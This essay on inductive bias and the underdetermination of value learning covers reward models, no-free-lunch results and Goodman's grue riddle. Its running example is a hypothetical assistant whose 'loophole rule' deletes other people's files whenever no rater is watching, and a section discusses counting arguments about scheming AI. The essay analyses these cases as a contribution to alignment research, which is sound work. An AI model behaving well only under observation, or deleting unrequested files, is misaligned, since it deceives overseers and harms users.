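# Inductive bias and the underdetermination of value learning from finite feedback

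## What does it mean to learn values from finite feedback?

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial system learn its goals from evidence about people, so that no programmer has to write the goals out in full. People provide this evidence, commonly called *feedback*, when they score a system's answers, choose the better of two answers, produce answers for the system to copy, or correct it when it goes wrong. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual reason for this approach: hard thinking alone is unlikely to produce a good specification of what people want, small errors in a specification can do real damage, and machine learning has a good record of finding one workable rule among a great many when given data.

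Feedback is always finite, but the range of situations a deployed system may meet is practically unlimited. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the data are sparse relative to the complexity of what they have to represent. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, learned what raters prefer from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million preference pairs. By comparison, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 10^100 different texts of only twenty tokens. Most of those are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any set of ratings that anyone could pay for.

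Finite feedback fits many rules that disagree about other cases, a situation known as *underdetermination*. Learning from feedback can still succeed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) treats it as an empirical fact that living things and machines often learn well. When they do, something besides the data has helped determine which rule they learn.

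### Sixteen kinds of case

Suppose an assistant program must decide whether to delete a file. Four yes/no features describe each case: whether the user asked for the deletion, whether the file is the user's, whether the deletion is reversible, and whether a rater sees the case. That makes sixteen kinds of case. Raters have judged all eight kinds that a rater sees. They can never judge the other eight, because a case stops being unseen once a rater looks at it.

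The raters approve of deleting a file when the user owns it and asked for the deletion. In every other case they see, they want the file left alone. Whether the deletion can be reversed doesn't affect their verdict. For simplicity, suppose also that they never disagree or record the wrong verdict.

A case together with its verdict is a *training example*. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a verdict on every possible case, rated or not, so a hypothesis about file deletion has to fill in all sixteen verdicts. It is *consistent* if it agrees with every training example. Here are three consistent hypotheses:

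- The request rule: delete if the user asked and the file is the user's, whoever is or isn't looking.
- The loophole rule: follow the request rule when a rater sees the case, and delete anything when no rater does.
- The caution rule: follow the request rule when a rater sees the case, and delete nothing when no rater does.

| User asked | User's file | Reversible | Raters' verdict, case seen | Request rule, case unseen | Loophole rule, case unseen | Caution rule, case unseen |
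|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | delete | delete | delete | leave |
| yes | yes | no | delete | delete | delete | leave |
| yes | no | yes | leave | leave | delete | leave |
| yes | no | no | leave | leave | delete | leave |
| no | yes | yes | leave | leave | delete | leave |
| no | yes | no | leave | leave | delete | leave |
| no | no | yes | leave | leave | delete | leave |
| no | no | no | leave | leave | delete | leave |

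The loophole rule and the caution rule each have a natural reading, though they may look contrived. A learner that has learned to avoid a rater's disapproval, and has some use for free disk space, behaves according to the loophole rule. One that has learned to delete only where a rater would be there to approve behaves according to the caution rule. Nobody could distinguish either rule from the request rule on the eight rated kinds.

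A trained learner's *generalisation* is the set of verdicts it gives on cases outside its training data. The term covers bad behaviour as well as good, including deleting other people's files when nobody is looking. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over another when both fit the training data. The idea goes back to *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980), which defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Ebtekar and colleagues use the term for the structural assumptions about the data that any inference from seen to unseen cases requires.

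Mitchell's definition is the broader of the two, which makes it more useful for trained systems. It covers the order in which a program tries hypotheses, a neural network's architecture and the text the network was pretrained on, even if nobody ever thought of these as assumptions. A bias in this sense is not a fault, because without one the learner in the file example would have no basis for judging any of the eight unseen kinds.

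### From feedback to a reward function or a policy

Training produces a reward function or a policy, and often both. A *reward function* assigns numbers to situations and actions to represent what an agent values. A *policy* says what the agent does in each situation. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy it might learn is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. For the file assistant, a reward function might give +1 for deleting a file that the user owns and asked to delete, −1 for any other deletion, and 0 for leaving a file alone. The policy that picks the higher-scoring action in each case is then the request rule.

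Trainers usually discard most of the information in ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 5, even though such ratings look like the most direct way to get such numbers. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which answer scored higher. Meta's Llama 2 also used the margin, so that a 5 against a 2 counted for more than a 5 against a 4, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

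Pairwise comparisons, then, do most of the work. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A *reward model* is usually a language model fitted with an output that produces a single number, which serves as an answer's score. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. The difference between the scores of answers A and B determines the probability the model gives to a person choosing A. This probability is one half if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and about 0.95 if A is ahead by 3. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave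 to the actual choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons rather than an absolute measuring instrument, and that its score stands for whatever the raters were responding to in the answers they happened to see.

In the file example, the rater compares "delete" with "leave" in each of the eight seen kinds, and the total penalty is a sum over those eight. A flexible enough reward model could therefore score deletion at plus ten or minus ten in any unseen case without changing the penalty. The model will still produce a score for each unseen case, and that score depends on how the model is built and what it learned earlier.

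A second stage then uses the reward model to train a policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Other methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Demonstrations can also be used to learn either a policy or a reward function. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, which looks for the policy that makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. If the assistant records the user clearing out her own folders for a week, behaviour cloning trains it to do what she did in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead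 looks for a reward function that would account for her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that it is preferable when the system has to outperform people, carry over to new environments, or be open to inspection.

Researchers have mostly used demonstrations to train language models by cloning, but Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, extract an explicit reward from demonstrations alone. They train a small classifier to tell the experts' answers from the model's own, using a handful of features of each answer, and reward the model for answers that look like the experts'. The choice of features is an inductive bias, in this case one that people can read.

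### Two gaps

There are two separate reasons why feedback may fail to fix what a system ought to do, and they call for different remedies.

The first is a *coverage gap*, where the data don't show how to judge cases that nobody has rated. In one such case, the user never asked for the deletion, the file is a colleague's, and it can't be recovered once deleted. The request rule leaves the file alone, while the loophole rule deletes it. Both rules fit the ratings, as do 254 others, because each of the eight unseen kinds of case can go either way.

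More data can narrow a coverage gap only if it includes new cases. If the raters had judged only six of the eight seen kinds, a rating of a seventh would have eliminated half of the remaining rules, while a thousand more ratings of the first six would have eliminated none. The file example is designed so that more data cannot close part of the gap, because raters cannot rate unseen cases. Real feedback has similar gaps when the feature that distinguishes a case also keeps raters from judging it.

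The second is an *interpretation gap*, which means that even a complete record of behaviour fits several accounts of what the person values. Suppose the coverage gap has closed and the learner has a table of what the user herself would say in all sixteen kinds of case. She approves a deletion whenever she asked for it and the file is hers. Like the raters, she gives the same verdict whether or not the deletion is reversible. She may not care about getting files back, or she may care a great deal but approve her own requests out of habit, without checking whether a deletion is final. Both accounts fit every entry in the table. But if she asks the assistant to wipe the only copy of her thesis, it should go ahead if she doesn't care about getting files back, and make a backup first if she is approving out of habit.

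More data of the same sort can't help here, because the table is already full. Asking her for her reasons may help, but only if her answers are better evidence than her approvals. We would have to assume that about her, because it isn't in the record.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an idealized version of the problem in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy* goal inference problem and thought it was far from solved. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that any reward function fits a complete policy like this table, given a suitable assumption about how the person's values turn into actions.

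Armstrong and Mindermann also distinguish the two gaps in inverse reinforcement learning. If an agent acts optimally, observers can resolve the uncertainty that matters about its rewards by watching it in a wide enough range of environments, but more environments may not resolve it if the agent makes mistakes of an unknown kind.

Both gaps appear in ordinary training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The label is the same whether the labeler values confidence or values truth and was fooled. More labels could at least address the separate question of how that labeler would judge a confident answer on a topic outside the dataset.

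### When the learner acts on its verdicts

A wrong extension of the feedback does little harm while a system only makes predictions. If it predicts that the user would approve of deleting a file, and she wouldn't, the file is still there and someone can check the prediction against what she says. If the system acts on that prediction, it deletes the file, and in half of the sixteen kinds of case the file can't be recovered.

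Acting on a rule also changes which cases come up. Suppose raters see 999 of every 1,000 cases and the learner has settled on the loophole rule. If the rule is only used to forecast verdicts, it is right at least 999 times in 1,000, which would pass almost any test. But suppose it guides an assistant whose job includes freeing disk space, and which can detect when raters are looking and choose when to run. The assistant will do most of its deleting when raters aren't looking, because the rule sets no limit there, so cases where the rule can be wrong are no longer rare.

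A system that has learned from demonstrations can make a small mistake that puts it in a situation the demonstrator never encountered. There it has only its inductive bias to go on, so another mistake becomes more likely. Lambert cites a classic result that if a learner errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's own situations, its total expected loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². Correcting the learner in the situations it actually reaches can reduce that to εL. With one error in a thousand steps and a run of a hundred steps, the two expressions equal 10 and 0.1. These are upper limits on growth, and Lambert cautions that for language models the result is an analogy rather than a guarantee.

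To show how bad the outcome could be, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves under a reward function and the best it could have achieved. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The theorem covers every conceivable reward function, including many that no human has ever had, so it doesn't estimate the typical damage. But it does rule out a policy that is safe whatever people turn out to value. Even the caution rule would fail a user who needs a file containing her passwords deleted by tonight.

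The interpretation gap does no harm when a system only predicts a person's behaviour, because all the rival accounts make the same predictions. It begins to matter when the system is supposed to do better than that person. Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of someone only lets the system mimic her. To do better, it needs an account of which parts of her conduct are mistakes, and a wrong account will lead it to correct things she meant and keep things she would take back. He grants that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple account of their errors is enough. He doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

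## Can training examples alone settle a new case?

Training examples alone cannot settle any case outside the training set, which can be proved by counting the rules that fit them. Suppose a learner must give one of k labels to each of n possible inputs, and has seen the right labels for m of them. A rule that fits those m examples can give any label to each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) rules fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of these rules, whichever label is chosen. The rules that fit the data therefore split evenly over the possible labels for every unseen input. Ebtekar and colleagues make this the first proposition of their argument.

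In the file example, the formula gives 2^8 = 256 rules that fit every rating. When no rater is looking, 128 of them delete the colleague's unrecoverable file without being asked, and the other 128 leave it alone. The raters rejected a deletion in otherwise identical circumstances when they were looking, but that doesn't change the split.

A learner that tries to avoid bias by treating every rule alike cannot generalize from the ratings to unseen cases. The weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data are its *prior*, and this learner's prior gives equal weight to all 65,536 possible rules for the sixteen kinds. The learner then eliminates every rule that disagrees with the ratings, and the remaining rules keep equal weights. Half of them favor deletion in any given unseen case, so the probability that deletion is right there stays at one half.

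Testing on held-out data doesn't help such a learner either. Suppose the trainers hold back two of the eight ratings, pick a rule at random from those that fit the other six, and test it on the two they held back. On average, one pick in four will pass. If they keep drawing until one passes, that rule will fit all eight ratings, but its verdict on each unseen kind will still be as likely to be wrong as right.

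### Two rules that fit the same three numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock does at 12. An unknown function sends each of these numbers to one of the 19. We observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11, and we want to know where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations. For each of the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion of those functions send 0 to that number.

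Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. A rival is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero whenever x is 4, 8 or 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ on all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so f₂ predicts 9.

One complaint about f₂ is that it comes from too rich a family. It is a cubic, and there are 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, enough to fit any three observations. A learner that chooses from such a family may *overfit*, doing well on the examples and badly on new cases. There are only 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀, so fitting three points with one of them is harder. Of the 6,859 possible sets of labels for three given inputs, only one in nineteen lies on a line.

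But f₂ belongs to a small family too. Multiplied out, it is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. Fixing the first two terms and varying the last two coefficients gives a family of 361 functions that also fits only one set of labels in nineteen. Neither the size of the families nor how unlikely the fit was favours the lines. If the truth is f₁, a learner confined to the rival family will usually *underfit*, meaning that it can't even match its training examples, and so will a learner confined to lines if the truth is f₂.

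Ebtekar and colleagues built the rival family from the three observations, and they admit that this feels like cheating. They ask why a reader who doesn't know how they chose the family would still find it tailored. A preference for low-degree polynomials can't be the general answer, because the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

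The file assistant has the same problem. If its designers allow only rules that ignore whether a rater sees the case, there are 256 possible rules, and the eight ratings eliminate all but the request rule. If they instead allow only rules that delete everything when no rater is looking, there are again 256, and the ratings eliminate all but the loophole rule. Once the designers have chosen a family, the ratings settle all sixteen kinds of case, but the two remaining rules disagree on six of the eight kinds that no rater sees.

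### Learning the bias from earlier problems

Experience might show which family to use. People have learned from experience that fitting a cubic to three points on a line is rarely worthwhile, and an assistant that has served many users might similarly learn what users tend to want.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer this by applying the same count to whole problems. They treat each problem as a single input, and the complete function that solves it as that input's label. For the file assistant, one label is a full table of sixteen verdicts, and there are 65,536 possible tables. Suppose, generously, that the assistant knows the full tables of a hundred earlier users, including the verdicts on unseen kinds, and that none of them depends on whether a rater is looking. All 65,536 tables for the next user are still consistent with what the assistant knows. In general, after m problems out of N, there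 are k^((N−m)n) ways to complete the series, and they are split evenly among the possible functions for the next problem.

A toy model of evolution shows why training examples alone can't settle a new case. In an infinite population, each creature is born computing one function that maps the numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Each day, every creature is tested on the same number, and only those that return that number survive. The tests on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the founders were an even mix of all possible functions, only one in nineteen survivors will pass a test on a new number on day four, the same rate as chance. Natural selection here works like updating a prior, and it can only use a skew already present among the founders.

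Real evolution presumably started from a skewed population, because simple arrangements of molecules compute some functions much more easily than others. Ebtekar and colleagues base their account of good bias on this idea. Experience is still useful on their account. A language model gets much of its bias from its pretraining text, but something other than that text made the model extend it in one way rather than another.

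### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known result of this kind in 1996. It applies to any learning algorithm, meaning any fixed procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a rule. Wolpert measures an algorithm's *off-training-set error*, which is its error on inputs that weren't among its examples. When this error is averaged over every rule that could be the true one, with each counted equally, all algorithms have the same average. If there are two labels, that average is one half.

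The file example shows why. Whatever verdicts a learner gives on the eight unseen kinds, exactly one of the 256 remaining possibilities matches all eight, eight match seven, 28 match six, 70 match four, and one matches none. Averaged over all 256, the learner makes four mistakes in eight. These figures are the same whether the learner picks the request rule, the loophole rule or the caution rule.

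Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses cross-validation to show how strange this is. In cross-validation, a trainer holds back part of the data, sees which of several algorithms predicts it best, and uses that one. In anti-cross-validation, the trainer uses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible truths, the two procedures do equally well. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, and he concedes that it is hard to construct a truth under which it wins. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation must rest on some assumption about which truths are likely, and that nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

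Most critics have objected to the averaging. Counting every truth equally assumes that the label of a new case is a fair coin toss, however many examples have come before. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that this assumption describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that cross-validation doesn't help there.

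Wolpert agrees that the real distribution of problems may be far from even, and says he uses the even average as a tool without recommending it as a belief. On his account, the mathematics shows that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. Pointing out that the real distribution is uneven doesn't establish which algorithm it favours. He also has a version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions, and in that version too, no algorithm does better than any other.

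Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this version is open to the same objection one level higher, since it weights every distribution equally. In their view, defenders of an algorithm don't have to prove first that the world is uneven. Wolpert has to justify the even weighting, and they think he hasn't. This seems right as a reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. It doesn't help a learner decide about the colleague's file, because refuting the even weighting doesn't supply another one.

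Some results of this kind need no averaging. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, studies learners that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict each next digit. He builds on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that works against any computer program making such predictions. Each digit is set to the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, and a second program could predict every digit correctly by running the first and reversing its predictions.

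Belot also points out that, for any method of prediction, an infinite numbered list can hold all the sequences on which it eventually stops making mistakes, but there are too many sequences on which it never stops to fit in any such list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the general lesson that every procedure that works from data alone fails in some situation where another such procedure would have succeeded, so there is no universal learner. This conclusion is weaker than Wolpert's because it allows one learner to be better than another over a wide range of cases.

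### What a learning guarantee covers

Learning theory nevertheless contains many theorems that guarantee good performance from a finite number of examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile these theorems with the no-free-lunch results by pointing out that the standard algorithms need a *model* as well as data. The model is often a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules the algorithm may choose from. The user chooses the model, which carries the inductive bias, and the guarantees are relative to that choice.

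The plainest example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks whichever rule in the class makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose the n examples are independent draws from some fixed distribution of cases, and call the probability that a rule errs on one more draw its *risk*. If the class F is finite, the expected risk of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

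√(ln|F| / 2n).

This holds for any distribution. The margin also grows slowly with the size of the class, which enters only through its logarithm. For the file assistant, even the class of all 65,536 rules gives a margin of only 0.024 after 10,000 ratings.

Learning theorists often state such results in *PAC* form, short for "probably approximately correct". For any chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, given enough examples, the chosen rule's risk will be within ε of the lowest risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is only probable because the sample may be unlucky, and only approximate because some error can remain even after a typical sample.

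Such a guarantee covers new draws from the distribution that produced the training examples, but not cases that distribution never produces. The file assistant's ratings all come from cases that a rater sees, so the request rule and the loophole rule both have a risk of zero, and a learner that settles on the loophole rule still satisfies the theorem.

The other limitation is that the best rule in a class may be a poor one, which is how the guarantees can be consistent with Wolpert's theorem. When there are many possible inputs, for nearly every possible truth no rule in a given small class does much better than chance, so a learner can come very close to the best in its class and still be wrong about half the time. Learning theorists also usually count errors on all new draws, including repeats of old cases, while Wolpert leaves the repeats out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the two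 measures often nearly coincide in practice. Wolpert replies that, however many inputs there are, a guarantee on one measure gives no reason to prefer an algorithm on the other without an assumption about which truths are likely.

Even so, a relative guarantee is enough to show that some algorithms make more sense than others. If a perverse algorithm picks the rule with the *most* training mistakes, the same mathematics in reverse shows that its expected risk will be within the same margin of the worst rule in the class. Somebody who has chosen a class therefore has a reason to prefer the algorithm that minimises training mistakes. Cross-validation has a similar defence. With m candidate algorithms and half the data held back, its expected risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), while the expected risk of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst. Sterkenburg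 and Grünwald can't think of any condition that would give an interesting guarantee for the perverse versions.

Designers who give the file assistant only rules that ignore raters can thus justify its choice of the request rule only as far as they can justify that restriction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the reasons for choosing a class of rules will normally come from an earlier inference with its own assumptions, so justifying the choice soon leads back to the general problem of induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. They add that deep learning fits their account less well than older methods do, because its method and model are hard to separate. A team that trains a reward model on comparisons uses a large network that could represent a huge variety of rules, rather than writing down a short list of permitted ones.

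### The dispute over counting arguments

One might argue that if most of the rules that fit the feedback are bad, training will probably produce a bad one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a version of this argument about *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, for ends of their own. The argument is that many different goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that behaves well for the right reasons needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers that score well in training, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid them.

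Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in the AI Optimists blog post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so by the count at the start of this section, 19,999^(99,999,008) functions fit the training data. The share of these functions that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the network generalised to problems outside its training set.

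Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53 per cent on the test set, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though bad solutions lay close to it in parameter space.

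Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Several readers replied under the post that its parody should count parameter settings rather than functions. Training picks a setting of the network's parameters, and some functions correspond to vastly more settings than others. Suppose a learner's settings are strings of 100 bits, and that one function needs 20 of those bits to take particular values while another needs 60. Then 2^80 settings compute the first and only 2^40 compute the second, a ratio of about a trillion to one. A network that really adds can need far fewer constraints than one that stores millions of arbitrary wrong answers, so a count of settings may well favour addition.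 Some evidence suggests that real networks behave similarly. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network of a standard type, the functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the parameter space.

Counting parameter settings doesn't settle the question either, because training doesn't draw them at random. It starts from an initial setting and moves in small steps that reduce the error on the examples, so the result depends on the starting point, the steps, the order of the data and any earlier training. The relevant measure is how likely this whole process is to end at each rule. In principle, one could estimate it by running the process many times with different random starts and recording how often it ended at each rule. No one can do this for a large model, so any count used as a substitute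 needs justification.

An old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows why the selection process matters. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. What is the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle? It is one third if "random" means choosing two points on the edge, one half if it means choosing a point along a radius, and one quarter if it means choosing the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how the line is drawn. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses the puzzle to conclude that people who disagree about the goals of future AI systems should argue about the selection process, since the proportions depend so heavily on which space one counts in.

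Belrose and Pope refute any argument that counts functions equally and assumes that training does too, but they don't show that training favours the *intended* rule over every other rule that fits. The addition network was tested on problems of the same general kind as its training problems, and the functions that would have failed were mostly arbitrary tables of answers. The loophole rule is the request rule with one extra clause, so a measure that discounts arbitrary tables may discount it very little. A commenter under the post argues similarly that almost any goal, however simple, would lead a sufficiently capable schemer to give the right answers in training, so good training performance does little to narrow down its goals.

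A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) provides evidence for both sides. An agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went right and didn't collect it. Going right was a simple rule that fitted all the training levels, but it was the wrong rule. Placing the coin at random in only a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to correct it, although a vast number of other rules would still have fitted.

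A reader of the 2026 post objected that friendly goals would get a tiny share under almost any reasonable measure that didn't have a lot of specific information built into it. The post's author replied that this is itself a counting argument, one that counts measures instead of goals. By analogy, the author argued, very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite reliably. The author allowed that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how systems are actually trained. The author also thought that nobody really knows how hard it would be to build a training process that produces harmless goals as reliably as evolution produces legs.

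## Which patterns in the examples should be carried over to new cases?

Counting the rules that fit the feedback gives no reason to extend one pattern over another, yet people readily extend some patterns and refuse to extend others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* uses these examples to show that the form of the inference, which is the same in both, can't explain the difference.

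Goodman, an American philosopher, called a pattern *projectible* if its observed instances give reason to expect it in unobserved cases. The copper pattern is projectible and the third-son pattern isn't. He showed how hard it is to find a general test for projectibility in work from 1946 on, most fully in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*.

### Green and grue

Suppose gemmologists have examined a thousand emeralds and found every one green. Pick some moment t in the future. Goodman then defines a new word:

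A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a given time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

A stone is grue if it is green and first examined before time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t, so no stone has to change colour to be grue. All thousand emeralds are green and were examined before t, so they are all grue. A gemmologist could replace every "green" in her notebook with "grue" without adding or losing any facts. If instances support a generalisation, these stones support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". But the first emerald examined after t will be blue if the first generalisation is true and green if the second is. Anyone can define a similar word with red or yellow in place of blue, so the same thousand stones could support any prediction about the next one.

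The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time and that of "green" doesn't. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that only purely qualitative words, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, are fit for induction. Goodman's reply uses a second invented word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

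| | Green stone | Blue stone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before t | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before t | bleen | grue |

If people grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, we would have to mention a time to explain "green" to them: a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before t. Whether a word is purely qualitative therefore depends on which words one starts from. Speaks (2006) points out in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* that every predicate can be analysed into others that refer to a time, so referring to a time can't be what is wrong with "grue" in particular.

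Mentioning a time in a concept's definition isn't always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of an event occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that has a place in good cosmology.

*Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) distinguishes two tasks that are both called Goodman's riddle. One is to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable inferences, and the other is to justify drawing it there. Goodman pursued the first. He thought that people justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept, changing either where they conflict, and that nobody can ask for more justification than this, though most philosophers do. The first task is already a large one for value learning, since trainers would be glad to have a system that merely extended their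 feedback to new cases as they would themselves.

### A grue-like rule about files

In the file example, a deletion is *requested* if the user asked for it and the file is hers. The request rule permits only requested deletions. The loophole rule fits the ratings equally well but also permits any deletion that no rater sees.

Goodman's reply also applies if a designer wants to reject the loophole rule because it mentions raters. Suppose her language has two other basic words. A deletion is *cleared* if it is requested or no rater sees it, and *vetted* if it is requested or a rater does see it. Both words have a plausible meaning, since a cleared deletion is one the user wants or nobody is there to object to, and a vetted deletion is one the user wants or somebody is there to check. In this language the loophole rule is "delete whatever is cleared". The request rule is "delete whatever is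 both cleared and vetted", because only requested deletions are both. Neither rule now mentions a rater, and the loophole rule is shorter.

It would also be unwise to ban rules that depend on who is looking. An assistant shouldn't display a user's password when someone else can see the screen, and it may be right to read a message aloud only when the user is alone. The designer needs to know when an observer's presence should change what the assistant does, and she can't learn this from the ratings.

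The gemmologists have an advantage over the raters because, once t has passed, they can examine a new emerald and at least one of the two generalisations will fail. The raters have no such date to wait for. The user may eventually notice that her files are gone, but that evidence comes from outside the ratings and only after the files have been lost.

### Words with a track record

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word that applies to the same things, to generalise to new cases. People have often done this with "green" and hardly ever with "grue". When two hypotheses conflict but fit the evidence so far equally well, the one with the better-entrenched words overrides the other.

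In Goodman's full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has some confirmed instances, has no known counterexamples, has cases left to check, and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If two hypotheses conflict and neither has better-entrenched words, neither is projectible. A new word can also inherit entrenchment from a suitably related older word, which allows for some novelty.

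Both file rules meet the first three conditions, so the choice between them depends on how their words have been used in the past. Entrenchment favours the request rule, because people talk every day about what someone asked for and whose file it is, and nobody uses "cleared" in the sense defined above.

A common objection is that past usage is a historical accident, so entrenchment at best describes how people generalise and doesn't justify it. Dorst thinks this is too quick, since Goodman wanted a description. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that entrenchment fails even as a description. It is unclear when a past hypothesis counts as the same hypothesis, because scientists always use it along with others that change. It is also unclear how to count uses, since an experiment at home can be repeated thousands of times a day, while one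 at the CERN physics laboratory may take twenty years to prepare. In some clear cases entrenchment also gives the wrong answer, because it favours patching an old theory with special exceptions over adopting a new one that is simple and accurate.

That last problem is more serious for value words, because moral change often means refusing to apply a familiar word as before. In the United States before the Civil War, courts and traders applied "property" to enslaved people as routinely as to land. A learner that trusted the word's track record would have gone on applying it that way. A moral generalisation has a counterexample only when somebody judges a case differently, and the people judging had grown up with the same usage, so no observation could have refuted the generalisation as a blue emerald would refute "all emeralds are green". Opponents of slavery could appeal to other old words,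 such as "person" and "cruelty". But when well-entrenched words conflict and neither has the better record, neither hypothesis is projectible under Goodman's definitions.

### Similarities supplied by nature

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, looks for the answer in people's sense of which things are alike, and connects the grue puzzle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". He begins with a puzzle by Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to support the claim about ravens as a black raven does. Quine answers that ravens form a kind but non-ravens do not. He also counts emeralds and green things as kinds, but not grue things.

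Quine also offers a reason to trust this sense of similarity. He says it is presumably a product of natural selection, so far as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people to make reasonably successful predictions (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). It changes as a person grows up, and science eventually supplies its own standards. For example, zoologists group whales with cows, even though whales look like fish. Quine's explanation assumes evolutionary biology, which relies on induction, so it could not persuade anyone who doubted induction altogether.

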